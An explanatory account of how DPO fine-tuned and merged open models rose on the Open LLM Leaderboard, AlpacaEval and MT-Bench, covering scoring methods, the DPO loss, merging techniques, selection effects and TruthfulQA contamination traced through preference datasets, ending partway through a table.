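# DPO fine-tunes on open leaderboards and the correction for answer length, 2023 to 2026

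## The three leaderboards and the DPO method, 2023

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a method for training a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which a person or another model has marked the better answer. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler substitute for the reinforcement learning that large laboratories used to turn raw language models into assistants. Developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, retrain and republish, soon adopted it.

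Those developers compared their models on public leaderboards. The Open LLM Leaderboard, run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, tested models on questions with known answers. AlpacaEval and MT-Bench used GPT-4 to grade free-form answers. In late 2023 and 2024, DPO models took many of the top places on the Open LLM Leaderboard and scored high on the other two, and people began to doubt that the models were as good as their scores suggested. How justified that doubt was depends a good deal on how each score was produced.

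### The Open LLM Leaderboard

The leaderboard was a simple wrapper around the Evaluation Harness, an open-source testing library from the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI. The leaderboard began with four tests, described in Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard v1*: ARC (grade-school science questions), HellaSwag (commonsense inference, on which people score about 95%), MMLU (57 subjects from history to law) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common falsehoods). The Harness puts solved examples, or "shots", before each question: 25 for ARC, 10 for HellaSwag and 5 for MMLU. TruthfulQA nominally has none, but the Harness puts six question-and-answer pairs before each of its questions.

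In autumn 2023 Hugging Face added Winogrande (commonsense questions designed to be hard), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and DROP (reasoning over a paragraph of text) to its leaderboard. DROP did not stay on the leaderboard, and the archive has columns only for the other six tests and their average, which determined the ranking.

Five of the six are multiple-choice, so their scores depend on how the Harness marks multiple-choice items. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* works through an MMLU question about how glucose enters a muscle cell, with four options lettered A to D. The marking code from the Berkeley team that built MMLU compares only the probabilities of the four letters. Suppose a model gives A 0.30, B 0.20, C 0.10 and D 0.05 (invented figures). A is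 correct, so the model gets the point. It would still get the point if an irrelevant word had a probability of 0.31 and the model would have produced that word when writing freely.

Until mid-2023 the Harness compared whole options rather than letters. It scored an option $o$ after a question $q$ by summing the log-probabilities of its tokens,

$$s(o \mid q) = \sum_{t} \log p(o_t \mid q, o_{<t}),$$

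sometimes dividing by the number of tokens so that the length of an option did not settle the matter, and it took the option with the highest score as the model's choice. This sounds like a technicality. But under this rule Meta's LLaMA-65B scored 0.488 on MMLU and lost to Falcon-40B at 0.527, while under the Berkeley rule LLaMA-65B scored 0.636 and won by almost eight points. Hugging Face then set about rescoring the whole board with a revised Harness that matched the Berkeley code.

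Under either rule, the program only computes the probability that the model assigns to each of the fixed options in the test file. The model writes nothing, so it can't open with a friendly sentence, lay out its points in bullets or add a closing paragraph, even if it has learned to. Fine-tuning can raise the score only by moving probability towards the correct options.

GSM8K is the exception, because the model writes out a solution. The Harness extracts the final number and compares it with the key, so extra words don't raise the score. On DROP, extra words could lower the score. In Hugging Face's discussion thread *NEW! OpenLLMLeaderboard 2023 fall update* (2023), a user pointed out that Mistral 7B had correctly answered "10" but then continued with an invented passage about a basketball team, and that the metric had scored the entire text. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard* post on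 DROP reports that most models scored under 10 out of 100 on that test.

### Scores from a judge model

A prompt such as "compose a travel blog post about Hawaii" has no answer key. People can compare two such posts, but this is slow and costs money. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) studied the obvious shortcut, which is to have a strong language model, called a judge model, grade an answer or pick the better of two.

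Their MT-Bench consists of 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, reasoning, coding and extraction. In the second turn of the Hawaii question, the model must rewrite its post so that every sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4 reads each answer, writes a short explanation and gives a grade from 1 to 10, and the model's score is the mean of the 160 grades. The single-answer prompt used for this grading lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as factors for GPT-4 to consider. It doesn't include an instruction to disregard length, although the prompt Zheng and colleagues wrote for comparing two answers side by side does.

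"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" tested whether GPT-4's verdicts matched human ones, using votes from two sources. For MT-Bench, 58 expert judges, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes. Chatbot Arena, a public site built to reach a broader sample, collected around 30,000 votes in its first month. Visitors to the site put the same question to two anonymous models, vote for the better reply, and only then learn which models wrote them. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the expert judges 85% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. Including ties, the figures were 66% and 63%.

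That result did much to make judge models respectable. But GPT-4 agreed with people only about 70% of the time when two models were close in quality, compared with nearly 100% when they were far apart. The close comparisons matter most on a leaderboard, because neighbouring models are similar in quality.

Chatbot Arena later became the human standard against which researchers checked automatic scores. Its operators convert the votes into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, and the difference between two ratings gives an expected win rate. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) call it a "silver standard" because internet users may also reward surface features over hard-to-check qualities such as factual accuracy. The Arena was still the largest public source of human comparisons at the time.

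AlpacaEval, which Xuechen Li, Tianyi Zhang and colleagues released in May 2023, approximates such votes cheaply. It has 805 instructions and a baseline model, whose answers stay the same for every entrant. For each instruction $x$ the judge sees the entrant's answer $z_m$ and the baseline's answer $z_b$, in random order, and returns a preference $f$ between 0 and 1 for the entrant. The win rate of model $m$ over baseline $b$ is

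$$\text{winrate}(m,b) = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\left[f(z_m, z_b, x)\right],$$

that is, the average preference over the 805 instructions, in per cent. A model scores exactly 50 against itself, and swapping the two models turns a score of 70 into 30. Later work calls this figure the raw win rate, to keep it apart from corrected versions.

The project's documentation, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *alpaca_eval* page, describes two versions. In version 1, the baseline was text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and the judge was GPT-4, which picked a winner, so $f$ was 0 or 1 (identical answers counted as half each). On 3 January 2024, version 2 made GPT-4 Turbo both baseline and judge and replaced the verdict with a probability taken from the judge's token probabilities. If the judge's preference for the entrant on three instructions is 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, version 1 would count one win and two losses,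 for a score of 33.3, while version 2 would average the three preferences, for a score of 50.

The stronger baseline changed the scale far more than the change in arithmetic did. GPT-4 had a win rate of 95.3 under version 1, which left little room for higher scores. In the version 2 results reported by Dubois and colleagues, the entry with the same name scored 23.6. An AlpacaEval score without its version number is therefore close to meaningless. Small gaps also mean little. In version 1, Guanaco-65B scored 71.8 and Vicuna-13B scored 70.4, each with a standard error of 1.6 points.

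Low cost explains much of the appeal. According to the documentation on Ecosyste.ms, a version 2 run took under three minutes and cost less than $10 in OpenAI credit, whereas human annotators cost $300 per thousand comparisons. The version 1 judge matched the majority view of human annotators on 69.2% of comparisons, slightly more often than a single annotator matched the majority of the others (65.7%). The majority view is counted as correct here, although the documentation warns that crowd workers often favour style over factuality.

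### How DPO works

The older method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is ordinary training on example answers. Next, people compare pairs of the model's answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the answers they chose. In the last stage the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning pushes the language model towards high scores. A penalty holds it near its starting point. In symbols, training seeks the model $\pi_\theta$ that maximises

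$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $r$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model (a frozen copy of the starting model), the KL term measures how far the trained model has moved from it, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving.

DPO rests on the fact that this problem has an exact solution. The best possible model takes the reference model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward:

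$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\left(\tfrac{1}{\beta} r(x,y)\right).$$

$Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute it in practice, since it sums over every possible answer, and for this reason the formula had been of little direct use. Rafailov and colleagues turned it round to express the reward in terms of the model:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

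The standard account of preference data, the Bradley-Terry model, makes the probability that a person prefers one answer to another depend only on the difference between their rewards. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears in both rewards and cancels. What is left contains only probabilities that a computer can read off two language models. Write $u(y)$ for the implicit reward of an answer, which is $\beta$ times the log of how much more probable the trained model makes that answer than the reference model does:

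$$u(y) = \beta\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right].$$

The DPO loss is the resulting maximum-likelihood objective:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(u(y_w) - u(y_l)\big)\right].$$

Here $y_w$ is the chosen answer in a preference pair, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1.

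In a hypothetical example with $\beta$ at 0.1, the paper's default, the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −40 and the rejected answer −35. At the start of training the two models are identical, so both implicit rewards are 0, $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5 and the loss is $-\log 0.5 = 0.693$. Some steps later, the trained model gives both answers −38. The chosen answer's log-probability has risen by 2, so its implicit reward is $0.1 \times 2 = 0.2$. The rejected answer's has fallen by 3, so its implicit reward is $0.1 \times (-3) = -0.3$. The margin is now 0.5, $\sigma(0.5)$ is 0.622, and the loss has fallen to 0.474.

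The trained model now assigns the two answers equal probability. The loss has still dropped, because it depends on how each answer has moved from the reference model, not on which answer is more likely. Only the difference between the two movements matters, so the margin and the loss would have been the same if the chosen answer had lost 1 and the rejected answer had lost 6.

The size of each update depends on how wrong the current ordering is. The gradient weights each pair by $\sigma$ applied to the rejected answer's implicit reward minus the chosen answer's. In the example, this weight starts at 0.5 and shrinks to 0.378 as the margin rises to 0.5. If the margin had fallen to −0.5 instead, the weight would have grown to 0.622. Rafailov and colleagues report that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

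### Why small teams took it up

In RLHF, a team trains a reward model and then has the language model generate new answers throughout the last stage, which is slow and expensive. DPO skips both steps. It needs a fixed file of preference pairs, the model being trained and a frozen reference model. The loss takes about a dozen lines of code, and in the original experiments DPO worked with almost no hyperparameter tuning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also describes the method as simpler and more stable to train.

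Teams can use preference pairs they did not collect themselves. Rafailov and colleagues expected users to take public preference datasets. When the model that had produced the answers was unavailable, they first fine-tuned a substitute on the chosen answers and used it as the reference model. Most open developers were in this situation. Hugging Face trained Zephyr, the best-known early example, on UltraFeedback, a public dataset whose preferences came from GPT-4 rather than people. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found that DPO was part of the training of nine of the top ten models on the Open LLM Leaderboard in March 2024.

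The original evidence for DPO was decent but came from models of at most 6 billion parameters. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written reference summaries about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO, the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm. Human raters who compared DPO and PPO summaries directly chose DPO's 58% of the time. Rafailov and colleagues had already switched to a judge prompt that asked for concision, because they had seen GPT-4 favour longer and more repetitive summaries than people did.

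### Fixed answers and judged answers

The same training can affect scores very differently on a test with an answer key, such as MMLU, and a test with a judge, such as MT-Bench. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT. Training on only about 3,000 conversations raised its MT-Bench score from 2.74 to 5.95, but its MMLU score rose only from 35.2 to 37.3. Training on the full collection, about 77 times as much text, raised MMLU to 47.1 and left MT-Bench almost unchanged at 6.00. They concluded that a small dataset can quickly teach a model a style that GPT-4 rates highly without adding much knowledge.

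Scores on the two kinds of test can also be inflated in different ways. The answer key for a fixed-answer board is public. A model that saw the test questions during training, which is called contamination, will put more probability on the right options whether or not it could have worked them out. A developer can also submit many variants of a model and keep the one that scores best; Hugging Face counts over 11,000 models evaluated on the board and its successor since 2023. Both problems come from the data, the parent models or the choice among finished models, and DPO's formula plays no special part in either.

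AlpacaEval and MT-Bench have no answer key to memorise, and training on leaked MMLU questions will not help a model write a better blog post. Their weakness is that the judge, GPT-4, rewards some features of an answer, above all length, more than people would. A model can learn to produce those features from preference pairs that GPT-4 itself has labelled. When a DPO model scores higher on the Open LLM Leaderboard, one should therefore check its training data and the models it was built from, whereas for a higher AlpacaEval score the first thing to check is the length of its answers.

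## Late 2023: DPO-tuned and merged models fill the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard

Many of the DPO models that climbed the Open LLM Leaderboard in late 2023 had only about 7 billion parameters, and hobbyists made a good share of them. Most of these small models were derived from Mistral 7B, an open base model from the French company Mistral AI, and their developers used the same few public preference datasets. They copied this approach from Hugging Face and Intel.

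### The recipe

Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) described in *Zephyr* how Hugging Face turned Mistral 7B into the chat model Zephyr-7B. They began with SFT on about 200,000 dialogues written by GPT-3.5. They then ran DPO on UltraFeedback, which has 64,000 prompts, each with four answers rated by GPT-4. For each prompt, they used the answer with the highest mean rating as the chosen answer and a random one of the other three as the rejected answer. A training run typically took two to four hours on 16 A100 processors.

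Zephyr averaged 66.4 on the leaderboard's four original tests, one point behind Llama 2 Chat 70B, a model ten times its size. It scored 8 points lower than Llama 2 Chat 70B on MMLU but 12.5 points higher on TruthfulQA. Tunstall and colleagues used the leaderboard mainly to check that fine-tuning had not damaged the base model, while many of those who followed them were aiming for a high rank.

Intel's neural-chat was also a Mistral 7B model tuned with DPO on machine-labelled pairs. Intel published the pairs as a dataset called orca_dpo_pairs, so hobbyists could now repeat the whole procedure. In Hugging Face's *[FLAG] CultriX/MistralTrix-v1* thread, CultriX, a self-described amateur, explained that they had trained MistralTrix by copying Intel's process and using Intel's pairs. The 200 training steps, of 16 pairs each, took about an hour on one GPU in Google Colab. The developer of another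 DPO fine-tune, Hugging Face's *MarcoroCapy-7B*, put the cost at about $20.

### How merging works

Merging took even less compute, because it combines the weights of finished models without any training. Most people made their merges with mergekit, a free library that Charles Goddard wrote. The user lists the parent models and their proportions in a short configuration file, and the program combines them. In his Hugging Face tutorial, *Merge Large Language Models with mergekit*, the developer Maxime Labonne says a 7B merge takes about ten minutes without a GPU. Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues (2024) report in *Arcee's MergeKit* that people have used the library to make thousands of merges.

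The simplest method is linear averaging. If $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the weights of two models, the merged weights are

$$\theta = (1-t)\,\theta_A + t\,\theta_B,$$

where $t$ is the share of the second model. A weight of 0.20 in one model and 0.30 in the other becomes 0.25 when $t$ is 0.5, and the program repeats this for all 7 billion weights.

Averaging the weights of two Mistral 7B fine-tunes can work because both started from identical weights and a short fine-tune changes those weights only a little, so a given unit still has much the same function in both. The error usually stays low along the straight line between two such models, a property called linear mode connectivity. Goddard and colleagues describe linear averaging, which relies on this property, as the foundation of most other merging methods. Simple averaging does not suffice for models with different initial weights,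 which may compute much the same thing with their internal units in a different order. If unit 12 responds to negation in one network and unit 80 does so in the other, averaging weight by weight mixes that unit with something unrelated.

The favourite method at the end of 2023 was spherical linear interpolation, or SLERP. For two weight vectors $a$ and $b$ the program first scales copies of both to length 1 and finds the angle $\Omega$ between them. It then combines the original vectors:

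$$\text{slerp}(a,b;t) = \frac{\sin((1-t)\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,a + \frac{\sin(t\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,b.$$

For the perpendicular vectors $a = (1,0)$ and $b = (0,1)$, with $t = 0.5$, linear averaging gives $(0.5, 0.5)$, which has length 0.71, so the merged weights are smaller than the originals. SLERP gives $(0.71, 0.71)$, which keeps the original length of 1. Labonne cites this as one reason to prefer SLERP.

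For fine-tunes of the same base model, though, the advantage is probably slight. Their weights point in nearly the same direction, and at an angle of 5 degrees both factors are 0.5005 instead of 0.5. Mergekit switches to linear averaging when the two vectors are almost parallel. Goddard and colleagues merged Meditron-7B, a medical model, with Llama 2 7B Chat, which was fine-tuned from the same base, and the two methods gave scores within half a point of each other on all six tests.

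SLERP merges only two models at a time, while TIES can merge more. TIES takes the changes that each fine-tune made to the base model's weights and drops the smallest. For each weight, it checks whether the remaining changes add up to an increase or a decrease, then averages only the changes in that direction. If three models changed a weight by +0.4, +0.1 and −0.3, the positive changes outweigh the negative one, so TIES averages 0.4 and 0.1 and adds 0.25 to the base weight. A plain average would add only 0.07. DARE, a related method, discards changes at random and scales up the rest.

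Merging can produce a model that scores higher than its parents on the usual tests. In the medical experiment, the linear merge outscored both parent models on all six tests, three medical and three general. On MMLU it scored 48.4, compared with 46.4 for the chat model and 33.1 for Meditron. This result comes from one pair of models with complementary strengths, whereas most leaderboard merges combined models that were already very similar.

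### The Marcoroni family

In one family of models, developers alternated between DPO and merging. A Hugging Face user called Q-bert made the first, *MetaMath-Cybertron*, by using SLERP to merge the chat model una-cybertron-7b-v2 with a version of Mistral 7B tuned on mathematics problems. Q-bert then merged *MetaMath-Cybertron* with Starling-LM-7B-alpha, a chat model from Berkeley. The resulting model, *MetaMath-Cybertron-Starling*, averaged 71.35 on the leaderboard's six tests, according to its Hugging Face page.

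Two developers separately applied DPO to that merge. Witzman (2023) trained *Go Bruins* for 200 steps on Intel's pairs and reported an average of 71.86, which placed it sixth overall and first among 7B models on 9 December 2023. He then ran a second round of DPO on pairs of sexually explicit role-play and reported an average of 72.07 for the resulting model, *go-bruins-v2*. The gain of 0.21 points may not be meaningful, and it is hard to see why erotic role-play would help with school science and common sense.

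The other developer, AIDC-ai-business, trained Marcoroni-7B-v3 on three public preference datasets, including Intel's. On 12 December Trong-Hieu Nguyen-Mau announced on Hugging Face that a SLERP merge of Marcoroni-7B-v3 and go-bruins-v2 had taken sixth place overall and first among 7B models. Both of those models were DPO fine-tunes of the same earlier merge.

Others repeated the step with small variations. Hugging Face's *Rabbit 7B DPO Chat* has the same two parents and merge settings, including each parent's share in each group of layers, with a further round of DPO. Hugging Face's *DonutLM v1* uses Marcoroni-7B-v3 and the same settings but a different second parent. The company MindsAndCompany merged Marcoroni-7B-v3 with two other models using TIES and then applied DPO, according to its *Model Card for mncai/mistral-7b-dpo-v6*.

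On 16 December, a DPO fine-tune of trinity-v1 ranked first among models of all sizes, not just its own size class, according to Hugging Face's *jan-hq/trinity-v1 DPO-trained on Intel/orca_dpo_pairs* (2023). Two days later, its developer warned that some of its training data might be contaminated.

In his tutorial, Labonne merged Marcoroni-7B-v3 with Mistral-7B-Merge-14-v0.1, itself a merge of several models. The result, Marcoro14-7B-slerp, was the best 7B model on the leaderboard on 2 January 2024. A DPO fine-tune of it held that position on 8 January, according to its page on Hugging Face (2024). Another DPO fine-tune of Marcoro14, again with 200 steps, scored 73.71. In *kellemar DPO Orca Distilled 7B SLERP GGUF*, decruz (2024) claimed that it was in the top five on 17 January.

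| Model | How its developer made it | Average | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Cybertron-Starling | merge | 71.35 | 65.24 | 55.94 | 71.49 |
| go-bruins | DPO on the model above | 71.86 | 65.02 | 59.24 | 69.90 |
| go-bruins-v2 | DPO on go-bruins | 72.07 | 64.75 | 59.70 | 69.67 |
| Marcoro14-7B-slerp | merge of Marcoroni-7B-v3 and another merge | 73.01 | 65.11 | 63.54 | 70.89 |
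| kellemar-DPO-Orca-Distilled-7B | DPO on Marcoro14 | 73.71 | 65.33 | 64.97 | 72.02 |

The average rose by 2.36 points from the first row to the last. A 9-point rise in TruthfulQA accounts for nearly two thirds of that gain. MMLU rose by less than a tenth of a point, so these rounds of DPO and merging did not add broader knowledge of the kind it tests.

The same imbalance appears well beyond this family. In Hugging Face's *Brainstorming*, a discussion about how to improve the leaderboard, a user compared Mistral 7B with the best of its fine-tunes on each test. The largest gains were 35.3 points on GSM8K and 30.6 on TruthfulQA, while the gain on MMLU was 1.1. Training on mathematics could plausibly explain much of the GSM8K gain. The TruthfulQA gain is harder to interpret, because it could come from preference pairs that reward careful answers or from test questions in the training data.

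A Hugging Face user raised this doubt about Marcoroni-7B-v3, which had gained 5 points on TruthfulQA from another round of DPO on models already heavily trained with it. In the user's private test, Marcoroni-7B-v3 scored 57 and the merge it came from scored 61. The user conceded that this was not evidence of contamination, but it does suggest that the model had not improved in every respect, despite its higher leaderboard score.

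Average scores kept rising anyway. A mid-January TIES merge based on Marcoroni-7B-v3 averaged 74.9, according to Featherless AI's *Marcoroni-7b-DPO-Merge* (2024). A February merge that was also trained with DPO on Intel's preference pairs averaged 76.17, according to Featherless AI's *NeuTrixOmniBe-DPO* (2024).

### The best of many tries

Part of such a climb would occur even if all the models were equally good. Suppose 100 merges would each average 72 over unlimited questions. The leaderboard has a limited number of questions, so each merge will score a little above or below 72 by chance. GSM8K, for instance, has 1,319 test problems, so a score near 70% has a standard error of about 1.3 points. Averaging over six tests, some of them much larger, reduces the error to roughly half a point.

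If the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected top score among $n$ equally good models is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best score}] = \mu + \sigma\, m_n,$$

where $\mu$ is their true average and $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. For 10 draws $m_n$ is 1.54, for 100 it is 2.51, and for 1,000 it is 3.24. With $\sigma$ at 0.5, the best of the 100 merges should therefore score about 73.25. That is 1.25 points too high, or more than half of the rise in the table, and the winner is no better than the other 99.

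The effect is smaller for real merges because they are not independent. They all answer the same questions, and models with shared parents tend to get the same ones right. If the errors of any two models have correlation $\rho$, the expected excess becomes $\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}\; m_n$, because luck that all the models share does not change their ranking. For 100 merges, the excess falls from 1.25 points to 0.89 at a correlation of 0.5, and to 0.40 at 0.9. It would be zero for 100 copies of one model, since they would all have the same score.

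However, selection happened more than once, because developers chose the parents of the next generation by their scores. Featherless AI's *MarcMistral-7B Overview* describes a later merge whose developer paired a model with a high MMLU score and one with a high ARC score. A merge that behaves much like its parents will tend to be right on the questions they got right by luck, so it keeps some of their excess score, and picking the best of the new merges adds a little more. Nobody has measured how much this contributed in the Marcoroni family. It could account for steps of a few tenths of a point, but hardly for a gain of 9 points on one test.

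Labonne eventually automated the whole procedure with a program called automerger, which drew two models at random from the leaderboard's top 20, picked either SLERP or a combination of DARE and TIES, and merged them with fixed settings. kosti's *A brief analysis of automerger data, feat. SLERP and DARE-TIES LLM merging* examined 110 of these merges on a different set of tests. Five models had served as the base for 47 of the 110, so the merges were not independent. Neither method was consistently better. Merges with higher TruthfulQA scores tended to score lower on the other tests, which again suggests that a merge could improve on TruthfulQA without improving elsewhere.

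The leaderboard as a whole received many entries. The results table in Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard Archive* has about 7,260 rows, covering models of every size and origin.

### Complaints, and the case for the models

In December 2023 the Brainstorming discussion opened with the complaint that merged and DPO-tuned models held the top ranks at every size, and that the leaderboard could no longer be used to tell good open models from bad ones. One user compared merging near-identical top models to medieval alchemy. Another described developers who picked the highest-scoring models, merged them and got a higher score, often without knowing that a parent model might be contaminated. Proposals included replacing the tests regularly, keeping new ones secret, or using MT-Bench, which one user thought "pretty decent".

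The complaint was right about which models held the top ranks. In March 2024, Park and colleagues found DPO in the pipelines of nine of the top ten models, which shows that the situation had lasted through the winter. Their count is weaker evidence of DPO's own contribution. By then DPO was popular and took little compute, so one would need to know how many lower-ranked models had also used it before crediting it with the ranks. Merging also spreads DPO, since a merged model has DPO in its history if even one of its parents was tuned with it.

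Hugging Face's staff took a milder view than the users. They agreed that contamination was a problem and said they were building tools to detect it, but pointed out that a contaminated model could still be useful. They thought the fixed tests measured certain tasks accurately but should be used alongside an evaluation closer to real use, such as Chatbot Arena.

Some evidence suggests the models were good. Zephyr, a 7B model that is not a merge, scored 7.34 on MT-Bench against 6.86 for Llama 2 Chat 70B, so it could at least look better in conversation than a much larger model. But GPT-4 graded MT-Bench and had also rated the answers in Zephyr's preference data, and Llama 2 Chat 70B scored two points higher on AlpacaEval. Tunstall and colleagues reported that Zephyr was much worse than proprietary models at mathematics and coding.

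Labonne also tested Marcoro14 on a second suite of benchmarks outside the leaderboard. It beat OpenHermes 2.5, a respected Mistral 7B fine-tune, on all four, but three of them overlapped with the leaderboard's tests. Only BigBench was separate, and he could not rule out that one of the models merged into Marcoro14 had been trained on that too. He assumed that Marcoro14 was contaminated and advised anyone who wanted a good model rather than a high rank to merge only models that were not themselves merges. Human votes in Chatbot Arena would have been a better check of its conversational ability, but he had no way to enter it.

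## December 2023 to February 2024: test questions found in the training data

Complaints about contamination in late 2023 were mostly suspicion, because few developers fully described their training data. But many of them used public preference datasets, which anyone could inspect. In December 2023, *Potential data contamination with regards to ultrafeedback-binarized and Nectar datasets*, a thread on the leaderboard's discussion page, reported that two of these datasets contained prompts from TruthfulQA. One was UltraFeedback-binarized, a version of UltraFeedback with the answers already sorted into chosen and rejected. The other was Nectar, which was easy to check because it lists the source of each prompt.

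TruthfulQA has no separate training set, so any of its questions in a training file is a test question. To take an invented example, suppose one question is whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. GPT-4 rates the answer "no" above the answer "yes", and DPO then raises the probability of "no" and lowers that of "yes". On the leaderboard, the Harness compares the probabilities of fixed true and false answers to the same question. Those answers come from TruthfulQA's own list, so their wording differs from the preference data, which language models wrote, but DPO has still trained the model on the exact question.

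In an earlier thread, *UltraFeedback contamination with TruthfulQA*, natolambert had already warned that UltraFeedback contained TruthfulQA prompts and that Zephyr-7B-beta and a model under development at the research institute AI2 had been trained on them. A maintainer asked for a list of affected models, but nobody supplied one, and the maintainer closed the thread for inactivity. Some of Zephyr's 12.5-point lead over Llama 2 Chat 70B on TruthfulQA, one of its best results, may therefore come from training on the questions.

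### From Nectar to the top of the leaderboard

This time a user called HDiffusion listed ten models from the leaderboard's top 20 and traced each to one of the two datasets. Two of the ten no longer had a page on Hugging Face, so HDiffusion named their parent models from memory.

One chain on the list starts with the user viethq188, who fine-tuned LeoScorpius-7B-Chat-DPO on Nectar. The team behind trinity-v1 then used LeoScorpius as one of the parents in a merge. Witzman, who had made the earlier go-bruins models, built go-bruins-v2.1.1 on trinity-v1. This is very probably the DPO fine-tune of trinity-v1 that led the whole leaderboard on 16 December. Only viethq188 needed to train on Nectar, because the other two developers started from weights that already contained whatever LeoScorpius had learned from the TruthfulQA questions.

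GreenNodeLM-v3olet-7B contained go-bruins-v2.1.1. Another developer had also merged go-bruins-v2.1.1 with the chat model OpenChat and had already submitted the result when he learned that one of the models in it was suspect. He asked how to withdraw it. A user replied that his model was a tiny part of the problem, since there were already merges of merges containing eight or more models.

It is hard to say how much of the advantage survives a merge. A linear merge in which LeoScorpius has a share of one half keeps half of each change that its training made to the weights, but not necessarily half of the gain on TruthfulQA. The merge could keep nearly all of the gain if the other parent learned the same questions from UltraFeedback.

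HDiffusion's list was also wrong about two models. It included SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct because the developer, Upstage, had named UltraFeedback-binarized as training data. Upstage had used a cleaned copy from AI2 that left out the TruthfulQA prompts, so neither SOLAR nor meow, a fine-tune of it, belonged on the list. A dataset's name was therefore poor evidence without knowing which copy a developer had downloaded. Eight of the top 20 models were still on the list after this correction.

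Nectar affected more models than the list suggests. Starling-LM-7B-alpha was also trained on it, and Starling was one of the models merged to make MetaMath-Cybertron-Starling, the ancestor of go-bruins, Marcoroni-7B-v3 and their many descendants. In *Discussion thread*, a page that Hugging Face opened for methods of detecting contamination, one participant pointed out that if training on Nectar was enough to count against LeoScorpius, the leaderboard would have to treat Starling and everything made from it the same way.

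### How the detection tool works

Finding test questions in a dataset shows that a model trained on it could have learned them, but not that it did. Such a search is also impossible when the training data are secret. Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2024), in *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task*, call this data-based detection and contrast it with model-based detection, which tries to infer from a model's behaviour what data it was trained on. Hugging Face's maintainers turned to a model-based tool.

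The tool came out of work by Shi, Ajith and colleagues, who had published *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* in 2023. Their method, Min-K% Prob, rests on a simple observation. A text that a model has never seen usually contains a few words that surprise it, while a text from its training data contains fewer such surprises. So the method takes the k per cent of tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability and averages their log-probabilities:

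$$\text{Min-K\%}(x) = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{x_i \in M} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i}),$$

where $M$ is the set of those least likely tokens. Take a sentence of ten tokens with k at 20. If the two most surprising tokens have log-probabilities of −9 and −7, the score is −8. After training on the sentence they might have −3 and −2, for a score of −2.5. (All these figures are invented.)

The program that Hugging Face used adds a reference model, because some texts are easy to predict whether or not a model has seen them. The program joins a test question and its answer into one text. The model under test and the reference model both assign probabilities to this text, and the program also generates 50 or 100 samples to compare it with. It gives each test item a result between 0 and 1. A result near 0 means the real item is suspiciously easy for the model under test to predict.

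The final score is the share of items with a result below 0.1, so 190 such items out of 200 give a score of 0.95. According to the instructions for *Detect-Pretrain-Code-Contamination*, a score above 0.85 makes it "highly likely" that the model was trained on the dataset. Nobody had shown how to convert this share into a probability that a model is contaminated, but people on the forum, including maintainers, often read a score of 0.99 as a 99% chance of contamination.

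The 0.85 threshold was also less well founded than it looked. In *Worries that I have with this implementation*, a discussion about a public version of the tool, a user said they couldn't find the number in the paper, and Yeyito confirmed that it came from the program's code. The user had also noticed that the program computed a slightly different quantity from Min-K% Prob.

### What the scores could and could not show

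Hugging Face's test of the listed models found that they were contaminated on at least TruthfulQA. It gave trinity-v1 a score of 0.96. Another user spent a day trying to reproduce this and never got above 0.75. Yeyito, with Mistral 7B as the reference model, got 0.35, and wrote that trinity-v1 looked no more contaminated than the average Mistral fine-tune. The maintainers had not said which reference model they used, which may explain part of the gap. Still, 0.96 is far above the threshold and 0.35 is far below it, so the results conflict on the one test whose questions were known to be in the training data.

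On GSM8K the results did agree. A user named tjtanaa and Yeyito each ran the test on trinity-v1 with Mistral 7B as the reference and got 0.95. This score is less damning than it looks on its own, because Yeyito had already found that Mistral 7B itself scored 0.91 and most of its fine-tunes scored around 0.95, as reported in *Tool*, the thread that announced the public version. Several people obtained the scores in the table using different settings, so small differences mean little.

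| Model | What it is | Score on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | base model | 0.91 |
| Zephyr-7B-beta | DPO fine-tune of Mistral 7B | 0.7 to 0.8 |
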